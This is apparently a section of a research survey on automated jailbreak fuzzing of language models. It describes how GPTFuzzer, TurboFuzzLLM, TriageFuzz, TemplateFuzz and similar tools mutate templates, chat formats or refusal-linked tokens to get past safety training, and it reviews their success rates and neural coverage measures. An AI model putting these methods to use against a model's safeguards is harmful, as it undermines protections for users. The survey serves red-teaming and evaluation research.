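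### Coverage of grammar rules

A grammar also provides a simple measure of coverage, the share of its possible replacements that a set of tests has used at least once. The arithmetic grammar in The Fuzzing Book's *Grammar Coverage* has 24 such replacements, including one for each digit. A fuzzer that chose among them at random needed about 138 characters of output on average to use them all, while one that preferred unused replacements needed about 52.

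This measure is too easy to satisfy for encodings. If a grammar has 20 transformations, a single prompt encoded with all of them would reach 100%, although probably no model could read it. Twenty prompts encoded with one transformation each would also reach 100%, without testing any combinations.

Havrikov, Kampmann and Zeller, in *From Input Coverage to Code Coverage*, developed a stricter measure that takes account of context. A k-path is a chain of k symbols in which each one comes from the replacement of the one before. The k-path coverage of a set of tests is:

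number of different k-paths in the tests ÷ number of different k-paths in the grammar

With k = 1, k-path coverage counts individual symbols. With k = 2, it counts each symbol separately for every context in which it can directly appear. In an example grammar for arithmetic expressions, the input "x+42" contains 12 of the 125 possible 2-paths, a coverage of 9.6%. The number of possible paths grows quickly with k, from 39 at k = 1 to 523 at k = 3 and 10,245 at k = 5.

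In a comparison on 24 ordinary programs, tests designed to cover k-paths usually ran more of the code than the same number of tests from an existing grammar-based fuzzer. They did so in 22 programs at k = 2 and in 23 at k = 3. Most of the gains were a few percentage points or less, although coverage of one program rose from 29% to 47%. The proposed explanation is that a program often handles the same element with different code in different contexts. A language model doesn't have separate code for each context, so this result doesn't carry over to it directly.

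For encodings, the counterpart of 2-path coverage is the share of possible ordered pairs of transformations that appear consecutively in at least one test. With 20 transformations and no repeats, there are 380 such pairs. Each three-step test contains two of them, so full coverage takes at least 190 three-step tests.

Whether covering pairs is enough depends on which combinations cause failures. Wan and Wang measured this by running every combination of five kinds of image distortion and five kinds of text distortion, each at four strengths. Of the questions that two models in the Qwen family answered correctly under all 40 single distortions, 26% to 29% were answered incorrectly under at least one of the 400 combinations. A set of 25 combinations that covered every pair of settings found only 53% to 57% of these vulnerable questions. Starting with the strongest distortions found 65% to 68%,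 and an order based on other models' failures found about 80%. Tests can therefore cover every pair in a design and still miss nearly half of the affected inputs, though the questions here were harmless and the percentages may not apply to jailbreaks.

Coverage also depends on how the tested system replies. *Language-Based Protocol Testing* (2025) used 5-path coverage to test message exchanges with five systems, including ChatGPT. A grammar of this kind describes the system's replies as well as the tester's messages, and a test can't cover a reply the system never gives.

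### What a grammar leaves out

An encoding grammar varies how a request is written, but the requests come from a separate source. Huang's results, for example, cover only the kinds of harm in HarmBench. *Inverting the Shield* (2026) instead generates tests from the clauses of a written safety policy, so each test can be traced to the rule it concerns. Coverage of policy clauses and coverage of encodings are separate measures, and a high figure for one is not evidence of a high figure for the other.

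A grammar also leaves out every transformation its author didn't think of. The h4rm3l language avoids this limit with a general-purpose primitive that can run any code, which lets it express every possible change to a text. But this means there is no finite list of transformations to count, so a tester can't say what share has been covered. Much of the search's success also came from people's knowledge of earlier jailbreaks, which is built into the language's specialized primitives. When Doumbouya and colleagues removed these and left only two general ones, the search became less effective. With the full set, the best 20 programs against GPT-4o averaged over 80% success by the tenth round, but with only the general primitives they were still below 70% after 80 rounds.

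### Validity and novelty

When fuzzing ordinary software, strict grammar rules produce more valid inputs but fewer unexpected ones. *Sample-Free Learning of Input Grammars for Comprehensive Software Fuzzing* (2018) compared the fuzzer AFL with a tool that learns a program's input grammar automatically. On three programs, between 73% and 78% of the grammar-based inputs were valid. Of the inputs that AFL kept because they added coverage, at most 50% were valid, and on one program none were. Most of AFL's inputs tested how the programs handled malformed input, which is useful if the bugs are in that handling.

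A grammar can also be too strict. The date parser's grammar in the first section exposes the bug by generating 30 February, but a grammar that gave each month its correct length would never produce that date. As a compromise, The Fuzzing Book recommends generating valid inputs from a grammar and then mutating them, so that some tests fall just outside the rules.

For language models, the boundary is less clear, because no parser rejects a badly formed request. If a tester encodes one letter of "capital of France" wrongly, the phrase may decode to "capitaw of France", which most people and probably most capable models would still understand. Slightly broken encodings can therefore be useful tests, although they are no longer strictly invertible.

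The opposite problem, a valid encoding that the model can't read, is more serious. Maddula (2026), in *Quad-State Safety Evaluation of Open-Weight Large Language Models on Non-Canonical Inputs*, used fixed rules to rewrite 300 harmful requests in six ways and sent them to five small open models. The models complied with 22.9% of requests in plain text. In one encoded form, which software can decode exactly, they complied with 0.13%, but 65.6% of the answers showed that the model had misunderstood the request. In the 343 cases where a model gave a harmful answer to a plain-text request, the same model misunderstood the same request in this encoded form 299 times and responded safely 34 times. Some models claimed to have decoded the message but answered a different question, in one case with a recipe for tomato sauce.

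The 65.6% figure may be somewhat too high, because the automated judge recorded misunderstandings more often than a human checker did. Even so, grammar coverage would count every prompt that the models couldn't read as a completed test.

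## What have the published language-model fuzzers done, and what did they find?

Since 2023, researchers have published at least seven fuzzers for language models. Most of them choose which tests to run based on past success, keeping inputs that have produced a jailbreak and mutating them again. None of the seven uses coverage in the strict sense. They also don't test encodings systematically, so their high success rates are mostly evidence of how well rewording prompts works.

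### From GPTFuzzer to TemplateFuzz

*GPTFUZZER* (Yu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) adapts AFL's loop to jailbreak templates, which are reusable pieces of text with a gap for any request. The fuzzer starts with a pool of 77 existing human-written templates. In each round it picks one and has ChatGPT reword, lengthen or shorten it, merge it with another, or write a new one in a similar style. It then puts a request in the gap and sends the result to the target model. A judge, a small model that the researchers trained on hand-labelled answers, classifies the attempt as a success or a failure. The fuzzer adds the new template to the pool if the attempt succeeded and discards it otherwise.

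Yu, Lin and colleagues (2024) published a revised version, *LLM-Fuzzer*, at the USENIX Security conference. The method is nearly the same, but they used harder requests and ran each experiment five times.

*FuzzLLM* (Yao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is closer to grammar-based fuzzing. Each template describes a class of jailbreak and has gaps for the constraints and the request, which software fills in many combinations.

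Later fuzzers mostly change one part of GPTFuzzer's loop. *Papillon* (2024) starts with an empty pool instead of human-written templates. A helper model writes a scenario for each request, and the first successes become seeds. Goel, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *TURBOFUZZLLM*, kept the templates but added five mutations and a way of learning which seeds and mutations work best. Their fuzzer also abandons a new template if it fails on the first requests. *JBFuzz* (Gohil, 2025) is designed for speed, with new seeds, simple mutations and a lightweight judge. Gohil reported an average ASR of 99% on nine models, at about a minute per request.

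*Not All Tokens Are Created Equal* (Chen, Meng and colleagues, March 2026) introduced TriageFuzz, which rewrites the parts of a request that contribute most to a refusal, without using templates. The target's internals are hidden, so TriageFuzz uses a second, open model, called a surrogate, to estimate which parts these are. The estimate is useful because models tend to refuse the same requests. When Chen and colleagues ranked prompts by each model's internal tendency to refuse them, the correlation between two models' rankings was often close to 0.9.

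*TEMPLATEFUZZ* (Shen, Xiao and colleagues, April 2026) changes the chat format, the fixed text and markers that separate speakers' turns, and leaves the request unchanged. It scores each new format on its attack success rate and on the model's accuracy on ordinary exam questions, so formats that merely confuse the model are penalized.

| Fuzzer | Seeds | Mutation | Feedback | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
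| GPTFuzzer and LLM-Fuzzer | 77 human-written templates | A language model rewords, merges or resizes templates | Past success | Small trained model |
| Papillon | None at first, then early successes | A language model writes or extends a scenario for each request | Past success | Small trained model, then GPT-3.5; GPT-4 for the final results |
| TurboFuzzLLM | Existing templates | GPTFuzzer's five mutations and five more | Past success of seeds and mutations | HarmBench's trained judge |
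| TriageFuzz | The request itself | A language model rewrites the parts most linked to refusal | The surrogate's refusal score | Trained safety classifier |
| TemplateFuzz | The model's default chat format | Software replaces parts of the format, often with text from a language model | Past success and accuracy on ordinary questions | Word-matching rules |

### Choosing a seed: exploring and exploiting

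A fuzzer with a limited budget can exploit the seeds that have worked so far or explore those it has hardly tried. Suppose it has three seeds, with these invented results after 20 tries:

| Seed | Tries | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 6 | 50% |
| B | 6 | 2 | 33% |
| C | 2 | 0 | 0% |

A fuzzer that only exploits will always choose A, but two tries are too few to judge C, since a seed that works 60% of the time fails twice in a row 16% of the time. A fuzzer that only explores will choose at random and use two thirds of its queries on B and C, even if A is the best.

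One compromise that Yu and colleagues tried is a standard formula called the upper confidence bound, or UCB. It gives each seed a score and picks the highest:

score = success rate + c × √(2 ln N ÷ (n + 1))

N is the total number of tries, n is the number of tries for this seed, and c is a constant that sets how much the fuzzer explores. The second term is a bonus for seeds with few tries. With c = 0.5, the scores are 0.84 for A, 0.80 for B and 0.71 for C, so the fuzzer picks A. If A fails, its score drops to 0.79, just below B's, and the fuzzer picks B next. With c = 1, the bonus counts for more, and the fuzzer would have picked C first.

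Yu and colleagues found that UCB tended to get stuck on the descendants of a few early successes. GPTFuzzer therefore arranges its templates in a family tree, with each new template below its parent. To pick one, it starts at the top and moves down to the highest-scoring child at each step, but sometimes stops early at an older template. It also gives less credit for successes further down the tree.

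In the USENIX version, Yu and colleagues compared these strategies on Llama-2-7B-Chat, an open model from 2023. The best template worked on 34.3% of requests when the fuzzer chose seeds at random, 53.8% with UCB and 57.8% with the modified tree search. Choosing seeds based on past success clearly helped, but the tree search's advantage over UCB is less certain because its result had a standard deviation of 3 percentage points across the five runs.

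Goel and colleagues got different results with GPT-4o as the target. TurboFuzzLLM's attack success rate was 98% with their learned method of choosing seeds and 72% with a tree search instead. It fell to 31% without the rule for abandoning bad templates, so a fuzzer can apparently gain more from abandoning bad templates than from choosing seeds well.

### Wording, chat format or encoding?

GPTFuzzer, LLM-Fuzzer and TurboFuzzLLM change the text around a request but not the request itself. Yu and colleagues listed this as a limitation of GPTFuzzer because a keyword filter could still detect the unchanged request. Papillon writes its scenarios in ordinary English, and its developers left ciphers and other languages to future work. TriageFuzz alters the request with a helper model that may reword or disguise a phrase, but Chen and colleagues did not report separate results for disguised phrases.

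TemplateFuzz comes closest to the unusual tokenizations described earlier, because it surrounds an unchanged request with unfamiliar tokens. But it isn't an encoding, since the model has nothing to decode.

Rewording and encoding probably exploit different weaknesses. Many of the templates set up a role or a story that makes refusal awkward, which fits competing objectives better than mismatched generalization. A model could resist every template and still answer requests in a cipher that its safety training never covered. The closest published work to a fuzzer for encodings is still the composition research by Huang and by Doumbouya and colleagues, and only the latter's h4rm3l used feedback to guide its search.

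### Past success is not coverage

Yu and colleagues state that LLM-Fuzzer has no code coverage to guide it, and none of the other fuzzers has an equivalent measure. Most of them discard a failed attempt even if it nearly succeeded.

Two of the designs partly make up for this. GPTFuzzer can try each template on 100 requests and use the fraction that succeed as the reward. A template that works on three scores 0.03, which is enough to keep it for further mutation. There is no partial credit when the fuzzer has only one request.

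TriageFuzz uses the surrogate model's refusal score to estimate how close a failed prompt came to succeeding, then makes more variants of the prompts with the lowest scores. Its feedback is the most similar to AFL's in this group, but it rewards closeness to a jailbreak instead of novelty. TriageFuzz could therefore favor ten almost identical prompts, whereas AFL would normally keep only the first of ten inputs that took the same path.

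Fuzzers that reward success alone can keep finding the same failures. Goel and colleagues found that GPTFuzzer's templates often worked on the same requests and failed on the harder ones. They changed the procedure to drop each request after its first jailbreak, so that only new successes count. This gives a crude measure of coverage for the list of requests, but not for the model's behaviour. A separate project by Zhou and colleagues uses coverage to guide prompt generation.

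### What they found

The table gives the main published results. "Best template" means the single template (or chat format, for TemplateFuzz) that worked on the most requests. "Best five" counts a request as a success if any of the top five worked on it.

| Fuzzer | Target models | ASR | Query budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPTFuzzer | Llama-2-7B-Chat | 60% (best template), 87% (best five) | 50,000 for 100 requests |
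| LLM-Fuzzer | GPT-3.5 Turbo; Llama-2-7B-Chat | 97%; 90% (any attempt) | Up to 500 per request |
| Papillon | GPT-3.5 Turbo; GPT-4; Gemini-Pro; Llama-2-7B-Chat | 90%; 80%; 82%; 58% (any attempt) | Up to 100 per request |
| TurboFuzzLLM | GPT-4o; five other OpenAI and Google models | 98%; 100% (any attempt) | 4,000 for 200 requests |
| TriageFuzz | Six open models; GPT-4o; Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88–96%; 84%; 80.5% (any attempt) | Up to 25 per request |
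| TemplateFuzz | Twelve open models | 90.5% (best template), 98.2% (best five), on average | 100 formats, each on 520 requests |

Nearly all the models these fuzzers were tested on are now outdated. TriageFuzz appeared in 2026 but was tested only on models from 2024 or earlier. TemplateFuzz is the main exception, with several targets from 2025, including Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. None of the results is for a named model from 2026, so they can't show how often a fuzzer would succeed against the systems people use now.

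The results about templates are more likely to last. Yu and colleagues ran GPTFuzzer on 46 requests for which none of the 77 original templates had worked against Llama-2-7B-Chat. They started only from seeds that had failed on every request tested with that model, and GPTFuzzer found a working template for 21 of the 46. A model's resistance to known templates is therefore weak evidence that it will resist variations on them.

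Successful templates also worked on other requests and models. When Goel and colleagues tried TurboFuzzLLM's templates on 100 new requests without further fuzzing, 95% to 100% of the requests succeeded with at least one template, depending on the model. GPTFuzzer's best five templates, found on three smaller or older models, worked on more than 60% of requests to GPT-4 and about 90% to Claude 2. A model may therefore be vulnerable to templates that someone found without querying it.

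TemplateFuzz alters a model's chat format, which anyone running an open model can do but users of a hosted service usually can't. Shen and colleagues therefore placed their altered formats inside ordinary prompts to five commercial models. Of 100 requests, the best format worked on 40% to 100%, depending on the model, and the best five worked on 80% to 100%.

### Why the success rates cannot be ranked

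TurboFuzzLLM has a far higher rate than GPTFuzzer in the table, but GPTFuzzer's own rate varies just as widely when different teams run it. Goel et al. and Chen et al. both used GPTFuzzer as a baseline, with HarmBench requests and similar numbers of queries.

| Target model | GPTFuzzer's ASR in Goel and colleagues' test (20 queries per request on average) | GPTFuzzer's ASR in Chen and colleagues' test (up to 25 queries per request) |
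|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 100% | 36.5% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 100% | 52% |
| GPT-4o | 28% | 5% |

The two teams used different judges and allocated queries differently. Goel and colleagues used one pool of 4,000 queries, so those left over from easy requests could go to hard ones, while Chen and colleagues set a separate limit for each request. GPTFuzzer has 77 seeds, so it can't try each one even once with 25 queries.

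ASR can be measured in several ways. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, LLM-Fuzzer's ASR was 58% for the best single template, 85% for the best five templates and 90% when it searched separately for each request.

Luck also inflates a best-template rate if the same requests are used to choose the template and to score it. If 500 templates each had a true success rate of 50%, the luckiest would probably score about 65% on 100 requests. Testing the winner on new requests, as Goel and colleagues did, removes this bias.

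Query counts are just as hard to compare. Shen and colleagues gave GPTFuzzer and TemplateFuzz up to 50 queries for each of 50 requests. GPTFuzzer succeeded on 8 requests and TemplateFuzz on 45, with almost the same average number of queries per jailbreak, 9.4 and 9.3. Those averages exclude the queries used on failed requests. With those included, GPTFuzzer used about 272 queries per jailbreak and TemplateFuzz about 15. Papillon's averages also exclude failures, while Goel and colleagues divided all queries by the number of jailbreaks.

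Results also depend on the choice of requests and seed templates. For LLM-Fuzzer, Yu and colleagues chose 100 requests on which all the original templates had failed, so its success rates are hard to compare with those on an unfiltered set. In earlier tests on 46 such requests, GPTFuzzer needed about 178 queries per request when it started from all 77 templates, but only 22 against the same target when it started from the five best.

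Judges also make errors. The judge that Yu and colleagues trained for GPTFuzzer wrongly flagged 2.7% of safe answers in a validation test. If such errors were independent, it would flag at least one of 100 safe answers 94% of the time. The true risk is probably lower because plain refusals are easy to recognize. Still, a search that stops at the first recorded jailbreak will sometimes stop at a false positive, and a larger budget makes this more likely.

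Shen and colleagues reported that their own judge caught 92.7% of jailbreaks, wrongly flagged 8% of safe answers and was 88.3% accurate overall. These figures are inconsistent, because overall accuracy is a weighted average of the judge's accuracy on jailbreaks (92.7%) and on safe answers (92%) and must fall between the two.

### How the papers measure up to the standards for fuzzing

Evaluations of software fuzzers had similar problems. Klees, Ruef and colleagues (2018) reviewed 32 papers in *Evaluating Fuzz Testing* and found a problem with the evaluation in every one. Because fuzzing is random, they recommended repeated trials with a statistical test. They also recommended equal budgets, long enough runs and comparison with a proper baseline.

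LLM-Fuzzer comes closest to adequate repeated trials, reporting averages and standard deviations from five runs. When the researchers removed either of two mutations, the best template's ASR fell by 2 to 2.5 percentage points. That is less than the standard deviation of 3 points, so there is no good evidence that either mutation helps.

Each main result for the other fuzzers is a single number. Chen and colleagues made every model always choose its most probable token, so their results don't show how much success rates would vary under normal sampling. The success rates in *Papillon* are all multiples of 2%, as they would be with 50 requests. With so few requests, a measured rate of 80% is compatible with a true rate of about 67% to 89%. The rate on Gemini-Pro rose from 80% to 96% as one setting changed, but without repeated runs it is hard to tell how much of that rise was due to chance.

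Goel and colleagues made one of the more careful comparisons, giving TurboFuzzLLM and GPTFuzzer the same number of queries, the same judge and the same mutation model. They also added some of their own improvements to GPTFuzzer. GPTFuzzer tries each new template on every remaining request, so 4,000 queries covered only 20 to 28 templates, compared with the 500 its developers had allowed. Raising the budget to 20,000 queries increased GPTFuzzer's ASR on GPT-4o from 28% to 69% and TurboFuzzLLM's from 98% to 100%, so the size of TurboFuzzLLM's lead depended heavily on the query budget.

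For this reason, a curve of ASR against queries is more informative than a single rate. Chen and colleagues provided such curves for up to 100 queries, but they counted only queries to the target and left out TriageFuzz's use of its surrogate and helper model.

The simplest baseline for a template fuzzer is the success rate of its seeds, the human-written templates it starts from. When Yu and colleagues tested GPTFuzzer's seeds before any fuzzing, the best one already worked on 99% of requests to ChatGPT and Vicuna-7B, an open model, so fuzzing could add almost nothing on that set. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, the best seed reached only 20%, so GPTFuzzer's 60% there is evidence that fuzzing improved on the seeds.

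An existing fuzzer can also serve as a baseline, but only if it works as well as it did for its developers. Shen and colleagues ran GPTFuzzer with a cheaper model in place of ChatGPT, and wrote that they had checked the change by reproducing the original results. But in their test, GPTFuzzer's best template had a 41.7% success rate on Llama-2-7B-Chat, down from 60% in the original paper. They also used different requests, so the cheaper model may not explain the whole difference.

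GPTFuzzer is a weak baseline at small query budgets. In Chen and colleagues' test on GPT-4o, it reached 5% after 25 queries, while PAIR, an older method in which one model repeatedly revises a prompt after reading the target's answers, reached 61.5%. PAIR was the best alternative tested, so TriageFuzz's 84% is an improvement of about 22 percentage points, much less than the comparison with GPTFuzzer suggests.

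Comparing a fuzzer with random search shows how much its feedback contributes. When Shen and colleagues replaced TemplateFuzz's guided choices with random ones, the best format still worked on 74% of requests to Llama-2-7B-Chat, compared with 95.6% for the full system. The guidance helped, but most of the success came from the kinds of change the fuzzer could make. None of the six fuzzers in the tables was compared with Best-of-N sampling, which keeps submitting randomly altered versions of a prompt, so it is hard to say how much of their success depends on fuzzing and how much on the number of attempts.

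## What could count as coverage for a neural model?

A coverage measure would let the fuzzers in the last section keep inputs that fail to produce a jailbreak but make the model do something new. Testers could also use the measure to report how thoroughly they had tested a model. Both uses require deciding what counts as a part of the model.

### Why code coverage fails

A neural network consists of layers of units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies the numbers it receives from the previous layer by fixed weights, adds the products and passes the total through a simple function to produce its output, or activation. One common function returns the total if it is positive and 0 otherwise.

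The software that runs a neural network executes nearly the same code for every input. Odena and Goodfellow (2018), in *TensorFuzz*, say this is because its branches depend mostly on the sizes of the network's matrices. In most of the networks that Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) tested in *DeepXplore*, a single random input ran 100% of the code but activated fewer than 10% of the neurons.

Odena and Goodfellow listed what a fuzzer needs from a substitute for code coverage. It should detect states that the network has not been in before, be quick to compute and work on any type of network. It should also be hard to exhaust and reward small steps, so that more fuzzing keeps bringing gains. *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) adds three requirements for any coverage measure: adding a test must never lower it, the order of the tests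 must not matter, and its maximum must be known so that testers can judge their progress.

### Counting neurons

In the formulas below, T is a set of test inputs, N is the number of neurons, and out(n, x) is the output of neuron n on input x. Pei and colleagues proposed the first measure, neuron coverage, as a counterpart to the share of a program's statements that a set of tests executes:

neuron coverage = (number of neurons n with out(n, x) > t for at least one x in T) ÷ N

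The threshold t is often 0. The text of *DeepXplore* and later work count a neuron if at least one test activates it. The formula printed in *DeepXplore* has "for all x" instead, which would count only the neurons that every test activates.

Neurons are only loosely comparable to program statements, because a neuron below the threshold can still influence the result, whereas a statement that doesn't run has no effect, as Yuan, Pang and Wang (2021) note in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing*. Coverage also depends heavily on the threshold. In *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks*, Usman, Sun and colleagues (2022) tested a small digit-recognition network on one set of 10,000 images and measured 100% coverage with a threshold of 0 and 24% with a threshold of 0.75.

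Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2018), in *DeepGauge*, replaced the single threshold with a range. They first run the network on all its training data and record each neuron's lowest and highest output. K-multisection coverage divides this range into k equal sections and asks how many of them the tests reach:

k-multisection coverage = (total number of sections reached, over all neurons) ÷ (k × N)

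Boundary coverage looks outside the range instead, at outputs that the training data never produced:

boundary coverage = (neurons pushed above their range + neurons pushed below it) ÷ (2 × N)

A variant, strong neuron activation coverage, counts only the upper end and divides by N.

K-multisection coverage is little use for ranking individual tests. *DeepGini* (2019) points out that one input normally reaches exactly one of the k sections of each neuron's range, so almost every input scores 1/k on its own. The measure is informative only when a tester looks at which sections an input adds to those already reached.

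Ma and colleagues also compared neurons within a layer:

top-k coverage = (neurons among the k most active in their layer for at least one x in T) ÷ N

A related measure, top-k patterns, records the k most active neurons in each layer for each input and counts the distinct combinations across all layers. Unlike the other measures, it is a count rather than a proportion.

### Measuring distances and spread

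Treating neurons separately misses how they behave together. TensorFuzz instead records the activations for an input as a single list of numbers, a(x), and compares it with the lists it has already stored:

x is new if the distance from a(x) to the nearest stored list is greater than L

The fuzzer keeps inputs that this rule counts as new and mutates them further, as AFL does with inputs that reach new code. Without the minimum distance L, almost every input would count as new, because activations are rarely identical. Odena and Goodfellow often got good results using only the network's final scores or the layer just before them, which makes the lists of activations much shorter. Later work calls the number of stored lists, or of clusters of similar lists, TensorFuzz coverage.

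This count depends on the order in which the fuzzer tests the inputs. Suppose three inputs each produce one activation, with values of 0, 3 and 6, and L is 4. In that order, the fuzzer keeps the first and third inputs. If it starts with the input at 3, it keeps only that input, because the other two are within 4 of it.

Kim and Feldt (2018), in *Guiding Deep Learning System Testing using Surprise Adequacy*, use the training data as the point of comparison. An input's surprise is the difference between the network's behaviour on it and on the training data. They argue that a good test should be surprising, but not overly so, since an extreme input may have little to do with the system's actual use. *Machine Learning Testing* (2019) describes two ways to calculate surprise. One estimates how likely the network was to have seen a similar input in training, and the other measures the distance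 between the input's activations and those of the training data. A later version measures distance from the average training activation, scaled by how much the training data vary in each direction. Whichever version is used, coverage divides the range from 0 to a chosen maximum into m equal buckets:

surprise coverage = (buckets that contain the surprise of at least one x in T) ÷ m

Yuan, Pang and Wang's own measure, Neural Coverage or NLC, has no thresholds or buckets. It uses the covariance of each pair of neurons in a layer, which is large when their outputs vary widely and together. A neuron's covariance with itself is its variance, the average squared distance from its mean. For each layer, NLC averages the absolute values of all these numbers, and it then adds up the layers:

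NLC = sum over layers of [ (sum over all i and j of |cov(i, j)|) ÷ m² ]

Here m is the number of neurons in the layer. A high value means that the tests made the neurons' outputs vary a lot.

NLC fails all three of Kim, Humbatova and colleagues' requirements. In their example, two tests produce outputs of +10 and −10 in a single neuron, which gives a variance of 100. Adding tests with outputs of +5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5, even though the original tests are still in the set. Yuan, Pang and Wang anticipated this and update the value only when it rises, but then the result depends on the order of the tests. If the ±5 tests come first, the value rises from 25 to 62.5, and if the ±10 tests come first, it stays at 100. NLC also has no maximum, so a tester can't judge from a value of 5,000 whether to stop.

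Adding up covariances loses information too. Kim and colleagues describe two layers of three neurons, each neuron with a variance of 4. In one layer, the first neuron has a covariance of 1 with the second, and the second has a covariance of 1 with the third. In the other, the first and third have a covariance of 2 and the second varies independently. The entries of the covariance matrix sum to 16 for both layers. They suggest using the determinant instead, which measures the volume the outputs spread over. It is 56 for the first layer and 48 for the second. This would be hard to apply to a large model, because the determinant is zero unless there are more tests than neurons. A layer with 4,096 neurons would need at least 4,097 tests.

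### Two criteria that disagree

Take a single layer of four neurons whose outputs ranged from 0 to 1 on the training data, and three test inputs with these invented outputs:

| Input | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.4 |

A tester who has already run A can afford one more test. Is it better to add B or C?

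With a threshold of 0.5, A activates neurons 1 and 2. B activates all four, so A and B together have a neuron coverage of 100%. C activates only neuron 1, so A and C together stay at 50%.

K-multisection coverage with four sections per neuron gives the opposite result. A and B fall in the same top section for neurons 1 and 2, so B adds new sections only for neurons 3 and 4, and the pair covers 6 of the 16 sections (37.5%). A and C fall in different sections for every neuron, so together they cover 8 (50%).

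| Criterion | A and B | A and C |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage (threshold 0.5) | 100% | 50% |
| K-multisection coverage (k = 4) | 37.5% | 50% |
| Boundary coverage | 0% | 0% |
| Top-1 coverage | 50% | 25% |
| Distance between the two inputs (TensorFuzz) | 0.73 | 0.57 |
| NLC | 0.0225 | 0.0189 |

The settings affect the comparison as much as the choice of criterion does. With two sections per neuron instead of four, k-multisection coverage is also higher for B, at 75% compared with 62.5%. With a threshold of 0.75, neuron coverage is 50% for both pairs.

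These figures don't show which test is more useful, because that depends on how the network fails. Test B will reveal a failure that occurs only when neurons 3 and 4 are both high, while test C will reveal one that occurs only when neuron 2 has a mid-range output. Each criterion is a guess about which differences inside a network are likely to matter.

### Which criteria work at the scale of a language model?

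All these criteria come from work on much smaller networks, mostly image classifiers. In *Understanding the Effectiveness of Coverage Criteria for Large Language Models*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2024) examined which of them could still be used on language models.

| Criteria | Usable on language models? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage, top-k coverage, top-k patterns, TensorFuzz coverage | Yes | They need only the activations on the tests |
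| NLC | Yes | It works if testers skip the optional step of starting from training data |
| K-multisection, boundary and strong activation coverage | No | Finding each neuron's range means running all the training data |
| Surprise coverage (all versions) | No | It needs the activations on all the training data |
| Neuron path coverage and causal coverage | No | Their analysis of paths and causes suits only small networks |

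The main obstacle is the amount of training data. Zhou and colleagues needed 5.2 terabytes to store the internal states for 8,000 queries, or about 650 megabytes per query. They say those queries equal 0.0002% of the training data, so storing the internal states for all of it at the same rate would take about 2.6 million terabytes.

That figure is most relevant to the versions of surprise coverage that compare each test with every training example. Yuan, Pang and Wang estimate that the computation these versions need for each new test is proportional to the number of training examples times the number of neurons, compared with the number of neurons alone for neuron coverage. One of these versions of surprise coverage took more than 12 hours to assess a single set of tests on ImageNet, which has about a million training images.

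Activation ranges take up little space, only two numbers per neuron, but finding them takes a lot of computation because the tester has to run the finished model on its whole training set. Ranges recorded during training would not describe the final model, because the weights keep changing. Outside testers usually don't have the training data. They could estimate the ranges from a sample, but Zhou and colleagues warn that this may make the criteria less effective. If the sample is too small, the ranges will be too narrow and ordinary prompts will count as boundary cases.

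Causal coverage, in the last row of the table, uses statistical tests to work out which neurons influence which others. Zhou and colleagues put its running time at hundreds of times that of neuron coverage. Neuron path coverage, in the same row, traces the neurons that contributed most to a decision. It needs the network's weights and gradients as well as its activations, and its designers built it for image classifiers.

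Even the usable criteria require new decisions when applied to language models. An image classifier runs once per image, but a language model produces activations for every token of the prompt and answer. Zhou and colleagues took their main measurements at the last token of the prompt, because the model can draw on all the earlier tokens at that point. They also had to set a separate neuron coverage threshold for each of their four models, from 0.1 to 50, because the typical size of the activations differed so much. Neuron coverage percentages are therefore not comparable between the models.

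Top-k patterns are nearly useless as a coverage measure at this scale. With larger values of k, every new query formed a new pattern, so Zhou and colleagues set k to 1. Even then, 1,500 ordinary queries produced 1,500 different patterns in one part of Llama-2-7B-Chat. A fuzzer that keeps inputs with new patterns would keep every input, so the measure would give it almost no guidance.

Even a measure that is practical to compute can rise for reasons unrelated to safety. A request for a soup recipe and a question about medieval tax law probably activate quite different neurons, so adding them to a set of safety tests could raise neuron coverage without testing the safeguards.

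### RACC: coverage along directions linked to harm

Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RACC*, try to solve both problems by measuring coverage along a few directions in a model's internal states instead of across all its neurons. RACC stands for Representation-Aware Coverage Criteria. It works in five steps:

1. The tester chooses a calibration set of harmful prompts that spans the kinds of harm to be tested. Wei, Zhang and colleagues used 100 prompts, spread evenly over the categories of a public benchmark and kept separate from the tests.
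2. The model reads each calibration prompt, and the tester records its hidden state h(x), the list of numbers that a middle layer passes on to the next. The average over all the calibration prompts is μ.
3. Principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, finds the direction along which the calibration prompts differ most from one another, then the direction at right angles to it along which they differ next most, and so on. RACC normally keeps the first 64 of these directions, v₁ to v₆₄.
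4. For each test prompt, the tester calculates how far its hidden state lies from the average along each direction: fⱼ(x) = vⱼ · (h(x) − μ). The dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding up the results.
5. Six formulas turn these 64 numbers per prompt into coverage scores, which the tester averages over several middle layers.

To illustrate step 4 with invented numbers, suppose each hidden state has two numbers, the average μ is (2, 1) and the first direction is (0.6, 0.8). A prompt with the hidden state (5, 5) differs from the average by (3, 4), so its activation along this direction is 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5. If the threshold is 4, the prompt activates this direction.

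Three of the six criteria cover each direction separately. The other three cover combinations, and two of these use clusters. The tester forms the clusters by sorting the calibration prompts into M groups with similar activations, then records the centre of each group. In the table, n is the number of directions, and "some x" means at least one prompt in the test set.

| Criterion | Formula |
|---|---|
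| Safety feature coverage | Directions with fⱼ(x) > ε for some x ÷ n |
| Top-k feature coverage | Directions among the k highest for some x ÷ n |
| Feature intensity coverage | Bins reached by some x, over all directions ÷ (n × bins per direction) |
| Semantic cluster coverage | Clusters whose centre is the nearest one to some x ÷ M |
| Pairwise concept coverage | Pairs of directions that both exceed a threshold for the same x ÷ (n(n − 1)/2) |
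| Cluster boundary coverage | Clusters with some x that is nearest to their centre but farther than δ from it ÷ M |

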